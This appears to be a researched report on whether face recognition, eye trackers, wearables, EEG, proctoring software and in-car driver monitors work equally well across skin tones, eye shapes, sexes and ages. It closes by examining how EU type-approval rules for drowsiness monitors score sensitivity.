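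Accuracy has improved quickly. On one of NIST's tests, the rate of missed matches fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. The relative gaps between demographic groups have not reliably narrowed. The Federation found that some developers had greatly reduced their gaps since 2018, while other developers' gaps had grown. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps persisted in September 2026.

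### How much of the gap is skin colour?

The evidence that dark skin directly causes these errors is mixed, although newspapers have often described it as the cause. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) describes one study in which African American subjects had more false matches than White subjects, but the skin tone in their photographs didn't explain the difference. In another study, African American subjects had more missed matches. Poor capture of less reflective skin explained that gap better than race did, and this problem varied by camera.

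*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that among men under 40, African Americans had more false matches than White men, but among men of 40 or over, White men had more. Skin colour alone can't explain this reversal. Some of the disagreement between these studies may arise because many of them used different software and photographs. Still, a better camera is more likely to reduce missed matches than false ones.

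Poor images also seem to widen the gap in false matches between demographic groups. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, the gaps were negligible on passport photos. On CCTV stills and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average for Afro-Caribbean and Indonesian faces and for others from South and Southeast Asia, but almost absent for European groups. The false-match rate for women was 1.4 times that for men.

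Sample size may explain why the passport result appears to contradict NIST, which finds large gaps between groups in good portraits. NIST compares more than a billion pairs of strangers, enough to measure errors that occur once in tens of thousands of comparisons. A smaller study may find almost no errors in any group and reasonably describe the difference as negligible.

### Tests of British police systems

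Two official tests used the same 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, whose ethnicity, age and sex the testers knew. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the program that British police use to search their national database for a face. The testers mixed the volunteers' reference photos with about 180,000 others. With no minimum match score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

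The gaps appeared once the testers applied a cutoff. These are the shares of searches that returned a wrong person at a cutoff of 0.8, when the right person was not in the database, and the shares that found the right person at 0.9, when they were:

| Ethnicity | False match at 0.8 | Correct match at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a cutoff of 0.8, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so a single figure for all Black people greatly understates the rate for Black women. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 removed every false match in the test, but it also made the software miss more people, and it missed Black people most often.

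A stricter cutoff also has a drawback for the police. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police had version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was available, and that the vendor said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database adds that the Home Office has since bought a different algorithm and says tests found no statistically significant bias in it.

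A live system did much better in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which used video of volunteers walking through crowds in central London. At a cutoff of 55 on the system's own scale, with 18,000 people on the watchlist, the software recognised 89% of volunteers who were on the list and raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 of those who weren't. It recognised Black men most often (94%) and White men least often (86%), but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The recognition rate varied slightly more between filming days, from 84% on the worst day to 93% on the best.

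Only three volunteers triggered a false alert at this cutoff, even with 180,000 people on the watchlist, which is too few for a useful comparison. At cutoffs of 50 or below, false alerts were more common and the differences between groups became significant. The laboratory treats a system as equitable if it finds no significant difference, so a smaller test is easier to pass. The FDA's draft rule for oximeters makes a smaller test harder to pass, because the manufacturer has to show that the whole confidence interval lies within a limit.

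In a separate University of Cambridge study of live facial recognition in Essex, the system recognised only 50.7% of watchlisted actors at a cutoff of 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black participants than others. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says that the Cambridge researchers found the advantage in recognising Black men statistically significant, and that neither study found excessive false alerts. The force paused its deployments after the Cambridge study, but later concluded that the system could operate fairly at a cutoff of 55.

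*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (Wilding and Booth) reports that the cameras recognize Black people at a higher rate, which makes them more likely to target Black people. In a car, the group the monitor reads best would get the most reliable warnings. So a higher detection rate can help or harm a group, depending on what happens after a detection.

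### Eye tracking

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film it. Software locates the pupil and the small reflection of the lamp on the front of the eye. As the eye turns, the distance between the two changes. In a simple version,

horizontal gaze angle = a + b × (pupil position − reflection position)

The person looks at several known points, and the software chooses the constants a and b that fit best.

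Anything that hides the pupil or looks like it can cause eye-tracking errors. Glasses add reflections, and their frames can block the camera's view. Software may mistake dark mascara for the pupil. A drooping lid covers the top of the pupil, which lowers the centre of the visible part, so the tracker may place the gaze several degrees too low. Calibration can correct that error if the lid stays still, but not if it droops further as the person tires.

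In people with strabismus, the two eyes point in different directions. A tracker that averages the eyes may then place the gaze halfway between the two points, even if it locates both pupils perfectly. Older people can have smaller pupils, looser eyelids and bifocal lenses all at once.

In *The influence of calibration method and eye physiology on eyetracking data quality* (2013), Marcus Nyström and colleagues found that glasses, contact lenses, eye colour, eyelashes and mascara all affected data quality on a common laboratory tracker. Blue eyes can be harder to track because, under infrared light, a blue iris can look darker than a brown one, which makes the pupil harder to distinguish from it. In *Eye-tracking data quality as affected by ethnicity and experimental design* (2014), Pieter Blignaut and Daniël Wium reported poorer tracking in Asian participants than in African or White ones.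 Narrower eye openings are a plausible reason, but ethnicity is a rough substitute for measuring the eyelids.

The quality of eye-tracking data depends on the calibration procedure as well as on the participant's eyes. Nyström and colleagues got better data when participants themselves indicated that they were looking at a calibration point than when the operator or the software decided. A gap in data quality between groups could therefore come partly from how an experiment was run.

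Eye trackers cannot get a usable reading from some people. In a 2003 review of eye tracking in software tests, Robert Jacob and Keith Karn reported that trackers could not reliably follow 10–20% of participants. Equipment has improved since then, but researchers still exclude people whose calibration fails. Suppose calibration fails for 5% of one group and 30% of another, and the average error among the remaining people is one degree in both groups. The published accuracy will be the same for both, even though calibration fails six times as often in the second.

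### Optical heart-rate sensing

A smartwatch shines light, usually green, into the wrist and measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes more blood into the skin, and the extra blood absorbs more light. Melanin also absorbs green light strongly, so less light returns from dark skin.

Dark skin absorbs more light, but this affects heart-rate sensors less than oximeters. An oximeter has to measure the size of two dips in light accurately, whereas a heart-rate sensor only has to count heartbeats. Suppose the returning light is 1,000 units, each heartbeat changes it by 10, and the sensor's noise is 1 unit. If dark skin removes 70% of the light, each heartbeat changes it by 3 units, which is still enough to count. With a weaker pulse or a noisier sensor, the count would begin to fail in dark skin first.

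Movement can cause larger errors. When someone runs, the watch shifts on the wrist and blood moves around in the arm, and both can change the light reaching the sensor more than the pulse does. If the runner takes 160 steps a minute, the software may report a heart rate of 160. Tattoo ink blocks light much as melanin does, but it can be dense and uneven, and Apple warns that some tattoos interfere with its watch.

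The strongest evidence against a large skin-tone effect comes from Brinnae Bent and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*. They compared six wearables with an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical signal, in 53 people at rest and during activity. Accuracy showed no statistically significant difference across skin tones, but it differed between devices, and errors were on average 30% larger during activity than at rest.

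An earlier study by Anna Shcherbina and colleagues (2017) tested seven wrist devices on 60 volunteers and did find larger errors in people with darker skin, as well as in men, in people with a higher body mass index and during walking. Both studies are small for this question. If Bent and colleagues' 53 participants were spread evenly over six skin types, there would be only about nine of each, so the study could easily miss a moderate gap. But if dark skin made modern wearables fail as often as movement does, they would probably have seen some sign of it.

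Cameras can also measure heart rate, from tiny changes in the colour of the face. They collect much less light from the pulse than a watch pressed against the wrist, so skin tone should matter more. Ewa Nowara, Daniel McDuff and Ashok Veeraraghavan (2020) combined three datasets covering 73 people and more than 400 videos. Average performance fell significantly for the darkest skin type. The drop was larger for some algorithms than for others, and under certain conditions the method worked on every skin type. Good results with smartwatches are therefore weak evidence that a carmaker's camera can monitor every driver's heart rate accurately.

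### Brain-wave electrodes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signal is only tens of millionths of a volt, so the electrodes need good contact with the skin. Conductive gel usually fills the gap under each one. Thick or coarse, curly hair can lift an electrode away from the scalp, and braids can cover the spot where it should go. Poor contact raises the impedance, or resistance to the current, and the wires pick up more interference from movement and nearby electrical equipment.

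Researchers may discard poor electrode recordings, or not recruit people whose hair will take too long to prepare. Undoing braids for an experiment can take hours and cost money, so some people will decline. As a result, people with coarse or braided hair, many of them of African descent, are left out of the data before anyone can compare accuracy.

Arnelle Etienne and colleagues showed in *Novel electrodes for reliable EEG recordings on coarse and curly hair* (2020) that the hardware is a large part of the problem. They braided participants' hair into cornrows that exposed the scalp where the electrodes go, and designed electrodes that the braids held in place. Impedance was about a tenth of that with standard equipment. This is strong evidence of better contact, but modern amplifiers tolerate fairly high impedance, so EEG may not be ten times better at detecting a state such as sleepiness.

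### Software that watches exam takers

During the pandemic, many universities used software that monitors students by webcam during exams at home. It flags recordings in which, for example, the face disappears or the student keeps looking away, and a teacher decides what to do. This is probably the closest widely used equivalent of a driver monitor outside vehicles, though it is designed to detect cheating, not danger.

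In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues analysed results from one such program, Respondus Monitor, for 357 students in four courses. The software was significantly more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for a teacher's review. It was far more likely to flag women with the darkest skin than darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned students of either sex.

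Failure to find dark-skinned faces would explain part of this pattern, but would not easily explain the difference between the sexes. FaceReader failed to find Black men's faces about four times as often as Black women's, the opposite of what one would expect from the exam flags. Because both the programs and the images differ, this comparison can't identify the cause, but it suggests that one program's failures may not predict another's.

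A flag is a false alarm only if the student didn't cheat, so researchers need to know who cheated to calculate the rate of false alarms. For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Laura Bergmans and colleagues (2021) asked six of 30 students to cheat and five others to behave nervously but honestly. The software flagged none of the six who cheated. With so few cheats, its true sensitivity could be as high as about 39%, but that would still be poor for a system that subjects thousands of honest students to surveillance. The experiment was too small to compare skin tones. Repeating it with a sample like Yoder-Himes and colleagues' would show whether students with dark skin get more false alarms, and whether the software misses cheating by students it rarely flags.

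### Physics, training data and missing people

Some of these gaps come from physics, some from the data used to train the software, and some from who took part in the research. A gap can have several of these causes, and its size isn't enough to identify them.

Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, tried to isolate the effect of training data. They trained a face detector several times, leaving one ethnic group out of the training images each time, and tested every version on the same pictures. They kept the number of training images equal and balanced the difficulty of the test images across groups. The versions found these shares of the faces:

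| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

When Black faces were left out of its training data, the detector did two or three percentage points worse on them. But even when it trained on Black faces, it found them less often than those of any other group. Without training on any Asian or Indian faces, it still found them more often than White faces, which made up about 71% of the full dataset. The missing training examples therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest might come from having too few Black faces even in the full dataset, or from how cameras capture dark skin. One person labelled every face by appearance, so differences of about one percentage point are weak evidence.

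The variety of training examples can matter as much as their number, so a developer could have equal numbers from every group and still have a narrow sample of one of them. When Taati and colleagues trained a pain detector only on generated East Asian faces, it did worse on East Asian faces than one trained only on South Asian faces (57.2% against 71.4% on the ranking test, where guessing would score 50%). The generated East Asian faces were unusually alike, perhaps because the researchers named only nine nationalities when requesting them, compared with 43 for White faces.

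Better training data can still produce large improvements. About a year after *Gender Shades*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the same companies' programs and found that Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. This improvement came from changes to the software, so most of the original error was avoidable, even if physics contributed to it.

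Leaving people out of a study is harder to fix than leaving their images out of training data, because the study's results then don't show the problem. A developer can retrain a face detector after a test shows that it fails on a group. But if an EEG laboratory turns away people with braids, or an eye-tracking study drops everyone it can't calibrate, the accuracy figures don't include them.

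## Does driver monitoring work equally well for every driver?

Driver monitoring probably doesn't work equally well for every driver, but there seem to be no public figures on how large the differences are in cars on the road. Research models that detect drowsiness or estimate gaze have made more errors with some ethnic groups than with others, and drivers in China have complained that their cars mistake naturally narrow eyes for sleepy ones. Researchers trained these models mostly on ordinary colour images, often of only a few dozen people. Carmakers use infrared cameras and much more training data, so their systems may have smaller gaps, or different ones.

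### From infrared light to a warning

Small infrared lamps light the driver's face, and a camera sensitive to infrared films it. People can't see this light, so the system works at night without dazzling the driver. Infrared also passes through many sunglasses.

Software finds the face and marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the eyelids and the tip of the nose. When the driver's head turns, the nose moves further across the image than the eyes do, because it sticks out. The software can calculate which way the head is facing by fitting the landmarks to a three-dimensional model of a head.

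To estimate gaze, the software also has to measure the eyes. It can compare the position of the pupil with that of the lamp's reflection, as laboratory eye trackers do, or use a neural network trained to estimate the gaze angle directly from a picture of the face. It then works out which part of the car the driver is looking at. If something hides the eyes, some systems rely on head direction alone, according to *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for a British government agency. They would then miss a driver who faces forwards but looks down at a phone.

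Drowsiness detection depends mainly on the eyelids. The software measures the opening between them many times a second to detect each blink. It then calculates how far the lids move, how fast they reopen, how long they stay shut and how often the driver blinks. Sleepy people tend to blink more slowly and keep their eyes shut for longer.

A common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are mostly closed, usually defined as at least 80% closed. If a driver's eyes are that far closed for a total of 9 seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 15%. In *University of Iowa Research Sheds Light on Drowsy Driving*, Trefor Morgan of Optalert told AutoVision News that PERCLOS rises only at a late stage of drowsiness. Morgan has a commercial interest in saying so, because Optalert sells a rival measure based on blinks, but the claim is plausible, since a driver whose eyes are often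 80% closed is already struggling to stay awake.

All these measurements depend on the landmarks. If the software misplaces the upper eyelid, it also gets the aperture, the blinks and PERCLOS wrong. A project proposal in ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* says modern landmark models had trouble with people of some racial backgrounds and with facial hair, but gives no figures.

### Why a narrow eye can look like a closing one

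A camera sees a smaller eye when the driver leans back, so simple systems often divide the height of the eye by its width. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) describes a research system of this kind. The usual formula is

eye aspect ratio = (a + b) / (2 × w)

where a and b are the distances between the lids at two points along the eye, and w is the eye's width. For an eye 30 mm wide, an opening of 10 mm gives a ratio of 0.33 and an opening of 6 mm gives 0.20.

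Suppose a crude system counts the eye as closed whenever the ratio is below 0.18. Smiling, squinting and small landmark errors make the readings vary, say with a standard deviation of 0.02. While the drivers are awake, readings almost never fall below 0.18 for the one with the 10 mm opening, but about 16% do for the one with the 6 mm opening. If the system warns at a PERCLOS of 15%, it will repeatedly warn this second driver to take a break, however alert they are.

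The software could instead compare each eye with its own normal opening. At 80% closed, the first driver's eye would then have a ratio of 0.07 and the second driver's 0.04. This removes most of the false alarms in the example, but the narrower eye is still harder to measure. If each pixel covers 0.5 mm of the face, placing the upper lid one pixel too low reduces a 10 mm opening by 5% and a 6 mm opening by 8%.

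Carmakers rarely publish their rules, so it is unclear how many cars use a fixed threshold. Deans and colleagues list skin colour and how wide a driver's eyelids open among the features that may cause problems for camera systems.

### An audit of a drowsiness detector

The most detailed public comparison of groups is still the audit by Grzelak and Brandao. Each of its 60 participants supplied three ten-minute videos, one each for when they rated themselves alert, "low vigilant" and drowsy. The detector processed 30 blinks at a time and sorted each video into one of these states, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

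The researchers first repeated the procedure from the detector's original publication. They trained ten versions and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test videos, 67.2%. But choosing a version by its test score lets the test data influence the result. When they chose by performance on the training videos instead, test accuracy fell to 59.4%.

These are the results for each ethnic group with the test data kept out of training:

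| Group | People | Accuracy | Low-vigilance videos called drowsy | Accuracy when the group was left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 10 | 66.7% | 20% | 60.0% |
| Non-white Hispanic | 5 | 66.7% | 20% | 66.7% |
| East Asian | 7 | 66.7% | 43% | 47.6% |
| Indo-Aryan and Dravidian | 30 | 56.7% | 66% | 58.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 8 | 50.0% | 88% | 62.5% |

The detector tended to rate Middle Eastern participants as sleepier than they said they were. It classified seven of their eight low-vigilance videos as drowsy, though none of their alert videos. In a car, this error would trigger warnings too early. For this group, the detector never made the more dangerous error of classifying a drowsy person as alert, but it did so in 10% of drowsy videos from Indo-Aryan and Dravidian participants.

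The detector classified 12 of 24 videos correctly (50.0%) for the Middle Eastern group and 20 of 30 for the Caucasian group. Even if we treat every video as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 31% to 69% and 49% to 81%, so the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. The difference in low-vigilance videos, seven out of eight against two out of ten, is harder to attribute to chance, but it is also the most striking of many possible comparisons. Grzelak and Brandao conclude that the detector also did worse on East Asian participants, but in this test it was as accurate for them as for the Caucasian group.

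The most surprising result is that the detector read women better than men, although only nine women took part. It got an average of 233 usable blink sequences from each woman and 113 from each man, so women supplied about 27% of the sequences despite being 15% of the participants. The researchers suspect that features such as beards interfered with detection, and 24 of the 51 men had such features. Men also often touched their faces, which hid blinks or created false ones. But having more sequences didn't always mean higher accuracy. Non-white Hispanic participants gave the fewest, an average of 87 each, and their accuracy matched the best of the other ethnic groups.

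The researchers also trained the detector without each group in turn. They argue that it generalised poorly to people it had not seen, and accuracy on East Asian participants did fall by 19 percentage points when they were left out. But accuracy on women rose from 70.4% to 81.5% when the training data contained no women, and accuracy on Middle Eastern participants also rose when they were excluded. When the training data contained only the nine women, accuracy on men was 56.2%, almost the same as the 57.5% it reached with men included. Missing training data alone can't easily explain this pattern. Much of it could be noise, however, because the study had so few participants. The fall among East Asian participants comes from just four videos.

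The participants' own labels add more uncertainty, since one person may choose "low vigilant" for a state that another would call "drowsy". The participants also mostly sat indoors looking at a screen, and Grzelak and Brandao assigned them to groups by watching the videos. Their audit is a good reason to test commercial systems on each group, but we can't predict the results of those tests from its percentages.

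### Detectors that failed on South African faces

In *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2019) found a larger failure when they moved detectors from one population to another. They trained neural networks on three public datasets. One showed 18 people pretending to drive, another showed 14 people whose sleepiness had been measured, and the third had web photographs of about 2,400 people with their eyes open or closed. The networks were right 85% to 99% of the time on images from the same datasets that were held back from training.

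The researchers then tested the networks on 30,348 images from online videos of South Africans whose skin ranged from dark to light. Accuracy fell to about 50% for the networks trained on the two small datasets, which is what guessing between awake and drowsy would achieve. The network trained on web photographs lost only a little accuracy.

The networks that fell to 50% probably failed on nearly everybody, so skin colour probably wasn't the main reason. If they had stayed accurate on light faces and done no better than chance on dark ones, their average would have been above 50%. They had probably learned the details of a few people and a particular camera set-up. In one of the small datasets, the volunteers had sensors stuck to their faces. With so few people, the test images may also have shown people who were also in the training images, which would have inflated the original scores.

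The better network gives stronger evidence of a problem with dark skin. Ngxande and colleagues arranged the test faces in a grid with similar faces close together, then coloured each face by the size of the network's error. The errors clustered among the darker faces. Maps of which pixels influenced the network showed that it used facial features in the light-skinned examples but not in some of the dark-skinned ones. The researchers did not report accuracy for each skin tone, so the size of the gap is unknown. Their method has the advantage of not requiring anyone to sort people into races first.

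In a follow-up, *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), they tried to repair a detector with artificial faces. They made awake and drowsy versions of many faces using a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one makes images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. They then looked for real faces that the detector misread, trained it on artificial faces that resembled them, and repeated the process seven times.

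Without the artificial faces, the detector's accuracy was between 52% and 61%. After seven rounds, it reached 91.6% on test images not used in training. Choosing the faces carefully improved accuracy. On a separate set of images used during development, it reached 97% with targeted faces and 81% with untargeted ones. The 97% is probably too high, because the artificial faces came from that same set.

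The improvement shows that much of the original failure was avoidable. The researchers again didn't report accuracy for each skin tone, so it's unclear whether the system became equally accurate for all groups. They also warn that the method needs some real images of every group to start from and can't replace a representative dataset.

### Errors in gaze direction

Driver monitors track gaze as well as drowsiness. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested five research models that estimate gaze from ordinary pictures of faces. They trained the models on Gaze360, a public dataset of people looking in known directions. They classed the people in 118,650 of the images as Caucasian, 64,041 as Asian and only 12,950 as Afro-American.

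All five models made their largest errors on Afro-American faces. These are the average errors in degrees:

| Model | Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| MCGaze | 10.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| GazeTR | 10.2 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| PureGaze | 10.7 | 11.1 | 12.3 |

Errors were also 0.2 to 0.8 degrees smaller for women than for men, though not every model's difference was statistically significant. On a second dataset, four of the five models again did worse on Afro-American faces than on Caucasian ones. The fifth did better on Afro-American faces, but its average error was around 40 degrees for everyone, too large for the comparison to mean much.

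An extra 1.5 degrees of error moves the estimated gaze by about 2 cm on a surface 75 cm away. That matters little if the driver is looking at the passenger seat, but it can matter near the edge of a zone. Suppose a driver looks at a screen whose centre is 6 degrees below the area that counts as the road, and the monitor's vertical error has a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The monitor will misclassify about 7% of these glances as on the road. If the standard deviation is 15% larger, which is the relative gap for GazeTR, the share rises to about 10%.

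Production systems should be much more accurate than these models, since the camera and the driver's seat are in known positions. The study probably overstates its statistical certainty, because it treats every video frame as separate evidence even though many frames show the same person.

Akgül and colleagues tried three standard remedies: duplicating images from the smaller groups, sampling those images more often in training, and giving errors on them more weight. None worked consistently. With duplicated images, the gap in CrossGaze's error between Caucasian and Afro-American faces grew from 0.8 to 1.5 degrees, while PureGaze's shrank from 1.5 to 1.1. The researchers suggest that if low contrast makes some eyes harder to see, a model trained on repeated copies of the same poor images may learn more about their noise than about gaze. Ngxande and colleagues had more success by adding faces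 that the detector had not been trained on.

### "Small eyes" in China

The complaints from Chinese drivers are anecdotes, but they concern cars on sale. The blogger who protested to XPeng in 2022 had lost points under a scheme that gives each user of XPeng's assisted driving system 100 points a year. According to Carscoops, the company deducts points for misuse, and a driver who reaches zero must pass a safety test to get them back.

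Shine reported that XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, replied in about two hours and referred the complaint to the employee in charge of the system. XPeng acknowledged the problem. After the commentator Chang Yan complained, XPeng's rival NIO said it was looking into how to improve its own monitoring. Neither company seems to have published what it found or changed.

Notebookcheck's *Small-eyed electric car drivers suffer safety score deductions* reports that the blogger's deductions were for "prolonged distraction" and "frequent distraction", so XPeng's software may not have classified the blogger as asleep. The fault may instead have been in the gaze estimate, since a narrow eye opening hides more of the iris and pupil. Some deductions may also have been correct because the driver had looked away.

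The case of the Xiaomi driver who got more than twenty alerts on a trip provides better evidence about the cause. Xinmin Evening News (2025) reports that the alerts stopped when he opened his eyes wide and came back when he relaxed them. His sister drove the same car without getting any alerts. These comparisons suggest that the system was reacting to his eyelids. Xiaomi's customer service called the alerts normal and said that he could turn the feature off, but advised against it. Turning it off would also disable a safety function that slows the car to a stop when a driver fails to respond to the alerts for a long time.

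### Who takes part in drowsiness research

Researchers often study drowsy driving in people who are easy to compare. In NHTSA's *In-Vehicle Drowsy Driving Detection and Alerting* (2023), 72 men aged 21 to 30 stayed awake for at least 18 hours and then drove a simulator starting at 2 a.m. A third of them got no warnings, a third got lane departure warnings, and a third got both those and drowsiness warnings. The men who got both types left their lane about 0.10 times a minute, compared with 0.27 for those who got no warnings.

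The researchers had sensible reasons to choose young men, who are more likely to drive while drowsy. Leaving out differences of age and sex also makes the effect of a warning easier to detect. NHTSA advises caution in applying the results to other Americans. The experiment tested whether warnings help, not how accurately the system detected drowsiness, so it provides no evidence of a gap in accuracy between groups.

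A similar experiment, AAA's *Drowsiness and Decision Making* (2023), had a broader sample of 50 men and 40 women aged 21 to 55, with an average age of 31. But neither study included anyone over 55, and older drivers are more likely to have the drooping eyelids and small pupils that make eyes hard to track.

Some products exclude older people in the small print. Deans and colleagues describe the RVS-350, a fatigue monitor that drivers can buy and fit themselves. Its maker says that it does not work for people with one eye or with "white eyebrows, rough scars or wrinkles around eyebrows". The maker is honest about this, but a buyer with white eyebrows who doesn't read the specification could easily assume they are alert because the monitor hasn't sounded.

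### What is known about systems on sale

Recent tests of commercial monitors mostly compare products or types of behaviour. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (2025) measured how well three systems for commercial vehicles detected unsafe behaviour and surveyed heavy-vehicle drivers' opinions of them. *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025) tested a fourth system, made by Nauto, on driving behaviours the study's sponsor had selected.

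For *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), What Car? drove production cars round the same route twice. On one run the driver watched the road, to reveal false alarms. On the other the driver looked at the screen, out of the side window and down at their lap. This is useful for comparing cars, but it can't show how the results would change with a different driver.

Public tests that break down a production system's errors by skin tone, eye shape, age or eyewear are hard to find, and there may be none from 2025 or 2026. Deans and colleagues found no independent performance data for the monitors that owners add to their vehicles. Carmakers and fleet operators hold most of the data. They may have privately compared errors across groups of drivers, and the results could be good or bad.

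Suppliers interviewed by Deans and colleagues said the technology had improved greatly over the previous two or three years, partly because of new regulations and ratings and partly because they had far more training data. They said systems now cope better with sunglasses, beards, masks and difficult light. Most considered visual distraction easier to detect than drowsiness, though one said its system detected closed eyes very reliably. Despite these reported gains, Deans and colleagues concluded that it is challenging to make the systems work for every driver. They interviewed only eight organisations, including fleet operators.

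Part of the suppliers' case is credible. Melanin absorbs less light at longer wavelengths, so dark and light skin look more alike in infrared than in colour video, and the car's own lamps remove much of the problem of dim light. The gaps that Grzelak and Brandao, Ngxande and colleagues, and Akgül and colleagues found in visible light could therefore be smaller in a car. But infrared doesn't make narrow eyes look wider, so there is much less reason to expect it to help drivers like those in China.

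Hands-free systems also have a safeguard for drivers whose eyes the camera can't find. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which lets the driver stop watching the road in some conditions, won't switch on unless the camera detects the driver's head and both eyes. Ford's and General Motors' hands-free systems have similar requirements. This denies those drivers a convenience but avoids giving them a false assurance of safety. The safeguard doesn't help drivers whose eyes the camera finds but misreads, as in the Philadelphia crash.

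Deans and colleagues point out that carmakers can work this way because hands-free driving is optional, so they can rely to some extent on the driver being suited to the technology. A distraction warning that the law requires in every new car has to work for anyone who buys the car.

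## What must a driver monitor prove before it is sold?

In the EU, a carmaker must show that its drowsiness monitor works well enough on average across at least ten people. Its distraction monitor must work for at least one test driver, and the carmaker must submit evidence that it works for a representative part of the driving population. Neither rule sets a minimum result for older drivers, people with dark skin or people with narrow eyes. Euro NCAP, whose safety ratings are voluntary, expects monitors to work across a stated range of ages, skin types and eyelid apertures, but the detection rates it suggests are also averages.

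The two EU rules are part of type approval, the official check a vehicle model must pass before going on sale in the EU. Approval covers every car of that model, whoever buys it.

### Ten sleepy people

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the rules for drowsiness monitors. It has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The monitor has to analyse how the car moves, for example whether the driver is making fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones. Carmakers may add measurements of the driver's body, but the regulation doesn't require a camera that watches the driver. A monitor that relies on steering can't misclassify narrow eyes as closing eyes, though it may work better for some driving styles than others.

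Carmakers run the main test themselves, with participants in a simulator or on a road. The participants rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The monitor has to warn them at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at level 7. The carmaker then calculates the monitor's sensitivity for each participant.

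The monitor passes if its average sensitivity is above 40% or the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. For tests on an open road, these thresholds drop to 35% and 17.5%. A monitor can therefore miss more than half of the drowsy episodes in the test and still go on sale.

The scoring rules also make the monitor look more sensitive than it is. A warning counts as correct if the participant's rating just before or after it was 7 or higher. But a failure to warn counts as a miss only if the rating reaches 8 and, if the test continues, stays at 8 or above. Suppose 40 people take part, and 20 peak at level 7 while the other 20 reach level 8 and stay there. A monitor that warns 30% of each group gives 12 correct warnings. It misses 14 people at level 8, but the 14 it failed to warn at level 7 don't count. Its official sensitivity is therefore 12 out of 26, or 46%, and it passes.

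This scoring could also hide a gap between groups. Someone who is fighting sleep but chooses level 7 can add a success to the monitor's score but never a miss. If people in one group tend to underrate their sleepiness, the results will omit many of the monitor's misses in that group.

Carmakers may use a different reference measurement if they show it is valid. The options include brain-wave recordings, PERCLOS (the share of time the eyes are mostly closed) and the judgement of at least three trained raters who watch video of the participants. PERCLOS is a risky choice for testing a camera-based monitor, because both depend on finding the eyelids. If software misplaces a participant's eyelids in both measurements, the test will record agreement between two wrong readings.

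Under the rule, a carmaker can't leave out a participant just because the monitor missed their drowsiness. It must also hand over each participant's data, describe who took part and explain why they suit the vehicle's intended users. But the rule sets no quotas for age, sex or appearance, and its only example of a suitable participant is someone with a valid licence. The authority that reviews the file decides whether ten young men would be acceptable.

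The rules also set no limit on false alarms. Carmakers have to "avoid or minimise" errors, but the pass conditions use only sensitivity. A monitor could pass even if it repeatedly warned an alert participant with narrow eyes, a problem that drivers in China have complained about.

### An average or a lower limit?

The European Commission prefers the second pass condition, reasoning that it makes monitors equally effective for all drivers, but carmakers may use the first.

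Suppose a monitor detects 55% of drowsy episodes in each of eight participants and none in the other two. Its average sensitivity is 44%, so it passes the first condition. Whether it passes the second depends on what the confidence interval describes. The Commission explains the condition as meaning that 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%. That suggests a calculation based on how much people differ:

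lower limit = average − 1.645 × standard deviation

If the participants' results follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie above this limit. The standard deviation in the example is about 23 points, so the limit is about 6% and the monitor fails.

However, a confidence interval normally describes the uncertainty of an average, which is calculated by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of participants. With that division, the limit becomes 32%, and the monitor passes even though it never warns two people out of ten. So the protection the Commission wants depends on whether the regulation's equation includes the division.

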